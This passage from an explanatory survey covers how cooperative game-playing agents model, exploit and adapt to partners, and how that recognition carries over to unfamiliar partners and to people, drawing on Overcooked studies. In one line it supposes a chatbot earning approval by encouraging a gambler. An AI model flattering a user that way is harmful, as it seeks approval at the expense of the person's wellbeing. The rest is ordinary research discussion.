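The cooperative policy cooperates even with a partner who is about to defect, so anyone could exploit it. Morri and colleagues' agent avoids this by keeping a running measure of its partner's cooperation and switching to the defecting policy when necessary. In their experiments, one such agent could get partners with standard training to cooperate when they would otherwise have ended up defecting. The method covers only two players, which makes it clear whom to punish. It also assumes that both have the same actions and similar incentives, because otherwise swapping places would be a poor guide to the partner's payoff.

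### Exploiting opponents safely

Work on poker and similar games treats exploiting an opponent as a skill. In these *zero-sum games*, one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to play each move at random a third of the time. But *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that if an opponent has played rock a thousand times in a row, it makes sense to play paper more often than that.

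Doing so is risky. Suppose the agent raises its share of paper to a half and plays rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win earns 1 point and a loss loses 1, the agent gains an average of 0.25 points a round against an opponent who keeps playing rock, but loses the same amount to one who switches to scissors. *StratFormer* (2026), which describes a system for modelling opponents, calls this exposure *exploitability*, meaning the extra payoff an opponent could get over equilibrium by responding perfectly.

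*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) proposes a precaution in which the agent plays the equilibrium strategy first and exploits only opponents whose play is clearly far from it. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a compromise in which the agent assumes that its opponent will follow the predicted strategy only some of the time. For some settings, this makes the agent much less exploitable while reducing its winnings only slightly. Safe opponent exploitation is stricter, requiring that the agent still expect at least the value of the game, as Jeary and Turrini explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023). For games too large to solve exactly, they relax this requirement by using the worst-case payoff of the agent's own approximate strategy as the minimum.

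In the one-round demand game, the strict version would protect humans from the label. Only a demand of 4 guarantees the agent 4 points, so an agent that insisted on that guarantee would demand 4 whatever the label. This protection is a side effect, because the guarantee covers only the agent's own payoff. A rule designed to keep a chatbot safe from its users would not stop it from earning approval by encouraging a gambler, because doing so poses no risk to the chatbot.

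## Whether recognition carries over to unfamiliar partners and to people

An agent can learn to tell its training partners apart without learning to interpret the behaviour of partners in general. Training rewards the agent for using any clue that distinguishes those partners, and teaches it only the responses that suit them. An unfamiliar partner may show the same clue for a different reason, or need a response that no training partner needed.

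### A partner who fits no known type

In the earlier game, an agent earns 1 for matching its partner's choice of Left or Right. Suppose half of the training partners play Left 90% of the time and the other half play Right 90% of the time. The agent sees its partner's move after every round and can always take a safe action worth 0.7.

An agent that classifies its partner starts with even odds on the partner's type, so it takes the safe action. If the partner's first move is Left, the chance that the partner favours Left rises to 90%. Playing Left is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is more than the safe action is worth.

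Suppose this agent meets a partner who alternates between Left and Right. After the first Left, the agent plays Left and gets nothing, because the partner has switched to Right. The two observations cancel out, so the agent plays safe for a round, and the cycle repeats.

| Partner, over 20 rounds | Agent that classifies | Agent that always plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Favours one side, as in training | 17.6 | 14 |
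| Alternates | 7 | 14 |

The classifying agent earns half as much with this stranger as the general policy would. It still does better overall unless more than about a third of its partners alternate.

Treating a stranger as the nearest known type is often harmless. Someone who plays Left every time is more extreme than any training partner, but Left is still the best response. The alternating partner is a problem because it requires a response that the agent never learned. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* proposes grouping all possible partners by the best response to them and training with one from each group. An agent that learns all of those responses has a suitable one for any stranger. Most games have too many possible partners to work out every best response, so the paper's algorithm searches for a fixed number of these responses.

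Safe play works in this game because one action suits every partner. In a game without such an action, a general policy may be a compromise between the training partners, and may degrade no less with an unfamiliar partner than a policy that recognises partner types.

### New partners of a familiar kind

Researchers usually test whether recognition carries over by pairing the agent with partners it has not met before, but many of these are new individuals of a familiar kind. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains an agent with 16 self-play partners of varied style and skill, then tests it with a separate population made by the same procedure. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes its artificial test partners in the same way, though it also tests with people. Testing with partners made this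 way can reveal that an agent has memorised individuals, but it does not show whether the agent could handle a different kind of partner.

*NestRL* (2026) selects test partners more strictly. In a task where two agents collect three types of item, it uses test partners that cooperate poorly with the training partners. The established methods it compares are also trained with partners who each collect a single type of item, then tested with partners who can collect any of the three. In Overcooked, Biswas and colleagues found a weakness in agents that modelled their partner. These agents kept switching between recipes, much as the classifying agent does with the alternating partner.

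*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports a more favourable result for recognition. Its agent infers its partner's strategy during play. The researchers trained a version of it with each of three populations, all made up of 12 policies and three checkpoints of each policy. One population came from fictitious co-play, one came from Zhao and colleagues' method, and the third consisted of agents with built-in preferences. All the test partners also had built-in preferences, so two of the three versions met partners made by a different procedure from the partners they had trained with. Whichever population it had trained with, the agent beat a plain best response to the same population in most kitchens, but the plain best response won in Forced Coordination.

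Wang and colleagues included PACE in their comparison, an earlier method that trains an agent to identify which of its training partners it is playing with. The test partners had hidden preferences, such as a dislike of picking up dishes. They came from the same pool as the training partners, but the researchers picked a set that called for very different responses. The table gives average scores over five kitchens, and each score as a share of what a specialist trained for that partner would get.

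| Method | How it handles its partner | Average score | Share of specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Identifies the most likely training partner | 36.0 | 24% |
| Hidden-utility self-play with an encoder | Compresses recent games into a short summary | 40.2 | 29% |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | One recurrent policy | 41.8 | 30% |
| Hidden-utility self-play | One recurrent policy | 56.2 | 44% |
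| CooT | Reads the full record of recent games | 68.8 | 57% |

PACE scored lowest, below two methods that train one recurrent policy with a varied population. It came close to them in Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks work in separate areas. In a ring-shaped kitchen with several recipes, it scored 4.4, compared with 29.4 for ordinary hidden-utility self-play.

Misassignment would produce this pattern, but Wang and colleagues offer it as only one of several hypotheses. The summary of past games may keep details that don't matter for coordination, and this noise may disrupt training. PACE trains a summariser, an identifier and a policy together, which could make the disruption worse. If PACE also had low scores with its own training partners, poor training would be enough to explain the results, but high scores would make misassignment more likely.

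In these experiments, some partner-modelling agents do worse with unfamiliar partners than general policies do, while others do better. None of the experiments records which known type an agent assigned to an unfamiliar partner and then checks whether that assignment led to the wrong action.

CooT improves over roughly its first 15 games with a new partner. When Wang and colleagues replaced its partner with one that had a different preference, it took one to six games to recover. CooT's record holds only the last five games, so some of this delay may come from the old partner's games still being in the record. CooT also depended less on having many training partners than did an agent that imitates best responses without a record. When the researchers reduced the number of partners from 36 to 12, CooT's score fell by 24.0% and the imitator's by 41.5%.

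### Specialised and overfitted partners

How well an agent copes with strangers depends partly on what its training partners gave it to learn. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2024), in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, propose three measures of a population. They use a version of Overcooked with several recipes, and describe each game by the recipe X that a pair completes. If i is one pair of policies in the population and H is entropy, the measures are

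diversity = H(X)

specialisation = −E_i [ H(X | i) ]

overfitness = 1 − E_i [ R(i, OG) ]

R is the success rate when the pair's policies play with OG, an "oracle generalist" that represents an ideal partner that can cooperate with anybody. A population is diverse if it covers many recipes, specialised if each pair uses only one, and overfitted if its members fail even with OG.

The sum of diversity and specialisation is the mutual information between partner and recipe, which is how much an observer learns about the recipe by finding out who the partner is. The examples below show three simple populations, with four equally common recipes and entropy measured in bits.

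| Population | Diversity | Specialisation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each partner has its own recipe | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each partner picks any recipe at random | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| All partners make the same recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two populations are equally diverse, but only the first has partner types to recognise. Zhao and colleagues' entropy bonus doesn't distinguish between the two populations either.

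Charakorn and colleagues found that agents trained with unspecialised or overfitted partners were less robust. Training with unspecialised partners likely reduces robustness because they go along with whatever recipe the ego agent starts, so it never has to adjust. Overfitted partners cooperate only with the exact behaviour they are fitted to, so an agent may learn to meet requirements that no unfamiliar partner will have.

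Partners trained to fail with one another become diverse and specialised, but they also overfit, as the handshakes described earlier suggest. Charakorn and colleagues report that mixed play reduces the overfitting but can also reduce specialisation. Their alternative, SpecTRL, trains a new partner alongside each overfitted one and rewards it for completing dishes. The new partner learns to nudge the old one into cooperating, and so learns its recipe without learning to sabotage. A second version adds DAgger, an imitation technique in which the learner acts and the original policy shows what it would have done. This version removed the overfitting while keeping the population diverse. According to *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, agents trained with the new partners were more robust than agents trained with the original ones, but this doesn't show that the agents recognised their partners'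 recipes.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* applied a similar calculation to single actions instead of finished recipes. For each kitchen state, the researchers subtracted the average entropy of individual partners' choices from the entropy of the population's average choice. The partners trained with Sarkar and colleagues' method scored highest, at 0.429, followed by Zhao and colleagues' at 0.336 and fictitious co-play's at 0.309. The paper's own partners scored lowest, at 0.299, but the agent trained with them did best overall. This shows that the most varied population need not give the best agent, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the partners, because that agent also trained in many kitchens.

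*PopGen* (2026) found that the partners generated by self-play and fictitious co-play mostly concentrated on fetching onions, so a cook who prefers to handle dishes is unfamiliar to an agent trained with them. An agent trained with PopGen's own population served the soup when its partner fetched onions, and fetched onions when its partner took the dishes. Larger populations also raised its score with the strangers it worked with worst. That score is a better test for misassignment than the average, which can hide complete failure with a few partners.

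### Studies with people

People are the unfamiliar partners these agents most need to work with. Strouse and colleagues showed that fictitious co-play could improve agents' teamwork with people, and later studies compare more ways of preparing agents for it.

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people to test GAMMA, their method of generating training partners. Each person played one-minute games with nine agents in random order and rated each agent afterwards. The games used Counter Circuit and the harder kitchen with onion and tomato soup. The researchers trained five copies of every agent from different starting weights and picked one at random for each game, so the results do not depend on a single training run.

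In the harder kitchen, an agent trained directly with Zhao and colleagues' population scored 64, while one trained with partners generated from that population scored 88. The version that concentrated on human-like partners did best, beating the strongest established method by 60% in Counter Circuit and by 43% in the harder kitchen. But generated partners did not always help. When the generator learned only from a small set of human games, the agent outscored one trained with a cloned human in one kitchen but not in the other.

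The population that never learned to use tomatoes came from Sarkar and colleagues' method. Liang and colleagues explain that mixing an onion strategy with a tomato strategy can leave the kitchen in a state the pair can't recover from, so the method avoids putting partners with these strategies in one population. With the tomato strategy missing from the data, agents trained with either this population or the generator based on it did poorly with people, although the generator still helped somewhat.

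This is a real case of people outside the training range, but it doesn't show that the agents misclassified them. The agents had also never practised in kitchens with tomatoes in the pots, and Gessler and colleagues' experiments suggest that unfamiliar situations alone can make an agent fail.

People's comments are similarly hard to interpret. One participant put onions on the counter to save time, saw the agent start doing the same, and thought it had learned this by watching. It may have, or it may have responded to the onions on the counter. Ruhdorfer and colleagues report that people scored higher with agents trained by their method, Unsupervised Partner Design, than with any of the alternatives, and rated them more adaptive, more human-like and less frustrating. But participants in Jha and colleagues' study also rated that team's agent the most adaptive, even though it had trained only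 with copies of itself. High adaptivity ratings therefore show that an agent fits in with people, but don't establish that it recognises them.

An agent that learns from past games needs several games with the same person to show any benefit. Wang and colleagues therefore had 36 people play with four agents in random order, eight rounds in a row with each, in the Coordination Ring kitchen. The table compares these scores with the scores from games with artificial partners in the same kitchen.

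| Agent | Score with artificial partners | Score with people | Adaptivity rating | People who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 40.3 | 53.0 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitation of best responses | 26.2 | 51.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 41.1 | 40.5 | 2.2 | 5 |

CooT got the highest scores and ratings with people, though its lead in adaptivity over Zhao and colleagues' method was small. Nine comments described CooT as explicitly adapting. Participants had eight rounds to learn each agent's habits, so some of the improvement they noticed may have come from their own learning.

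In this kitchen, a good score with unfamiliar AI partners was a poor guide to how well an agent would do with people. Hidden-utility self-play roughly matched the leading agents when paired with AI partners, but came last with people. Even the imitating agent, which scored far below the leaders with AI partners, did better with people than hidden-utility self-play did.

### Sorting people by types learned from AI partners

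*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* comes closest to directly testing whether recognition carries over to people. While the agent played with people, the researchers applied the classifiers that predict an AI partner's training stage (early, middle or late) from the agent's internal state. On average, participants classified as late-stage reported the most experience with Overcooked.

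The link was loose, and self-reported experience is an imperfect measure of skill. The classifiers also had only three possible answers, each a stage of AI training, so they assigned every person to a stage even if none fit well. The result suggests that some of what the agent learned about skill applies to people, but it doesn't show that the agent then did the right thing for each person.

The agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, but it was more accurate for people who scored well, and so least accurate for those who most needed help. Poor players may be more erratic, or they may play less like the training partners. In the study, 73 participants each played a 200-step game with each of six agents, and this agent scored highest. The researchers acknowledge that its internal state captures broad skill level rather than what a particular partner intends to do next.

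### Telling human models from AI partners

Training populations sometimes include models of human players alongside AI partners, to prepare the agent for people. But a recurrent agent might learn to recognise the models themselves, and could then treat real people as a different type of partner. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, so this possibility is an inference.

Human models have habits that people and AI partners may not share, and an agent could learn to recognise the models by these habits. For example, Carroll and colleagues' behaviour-cloned human models acted at random after getting stuck for three steps. Liang and colleagues list people's slower actions among the difficulties of learning from human data, so an agent might also recognise a human model by its timing.

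Small differences in behaviour can add up to strong evidence over a game. Suppose a human model stands still on 30% of steps, an AI partner does so on 10%, and the steps are independent. Each pause multiplies the odds that the partner is a human model by 3, and each step without a pause multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. Starting from even odds, 9 pauses in 30 steps bring the odds to about 100 to 1 in favour of a human model. The agent could identify which kind of partner it has within the first tenth of a 400-step game.

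If a real person paused on only 15% of steps, the odds after 100 steps would instead be about 130 to 1 in favour of an AI partner. The agent would be this confident because training gave it only two options and this person's timing is closer to the AI partner's.

Mistaking a person for a cloned human matters only if the agent treats the two differently. If a cloned human that moves at random when stuck is blocking a corridor, the agent can wait for it to move. A real person may be waiting for the agent to move, so an agent that takes the person for a clone could stand there for a long time.

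Liang and colleagues' work provides some indirect evidence that human models differ from people. When they plotted games by playing style, their cloned human covered only some of the patterns found in human play. They also warn that an agent trained with one cloned human can exploit a test that uses another, earning a score that is a poor guide to how well it will play with people. They therefore judged such agents only by games with real people.

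However, training with a cloned human was the best of the established methods in the harder kitchen, so the clone was useful despite its peculiarities. But by the end of its training, that agent had no AI partners to distinguish from the clone. A mixed population gives an agent more opportunity to tell clones from AI partners, and possibly more reason to.

A direct test would be to train a recurrent agent with both AI partners and models of humans, then fit a probe that distinguishes the two from the agent's internal state. Applying the probe when the agent plays with real people would show whether it classifies them with the AI partners or with the models of humans. The experimenter could also add pauses to an AI partner's behavior, changing nothing else, and see whether the agent starts treating it like a model of a human. If so, designers could give both kinds of training partner the same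 range of pauses, so that the agent couldn't use timing to tell them apart.
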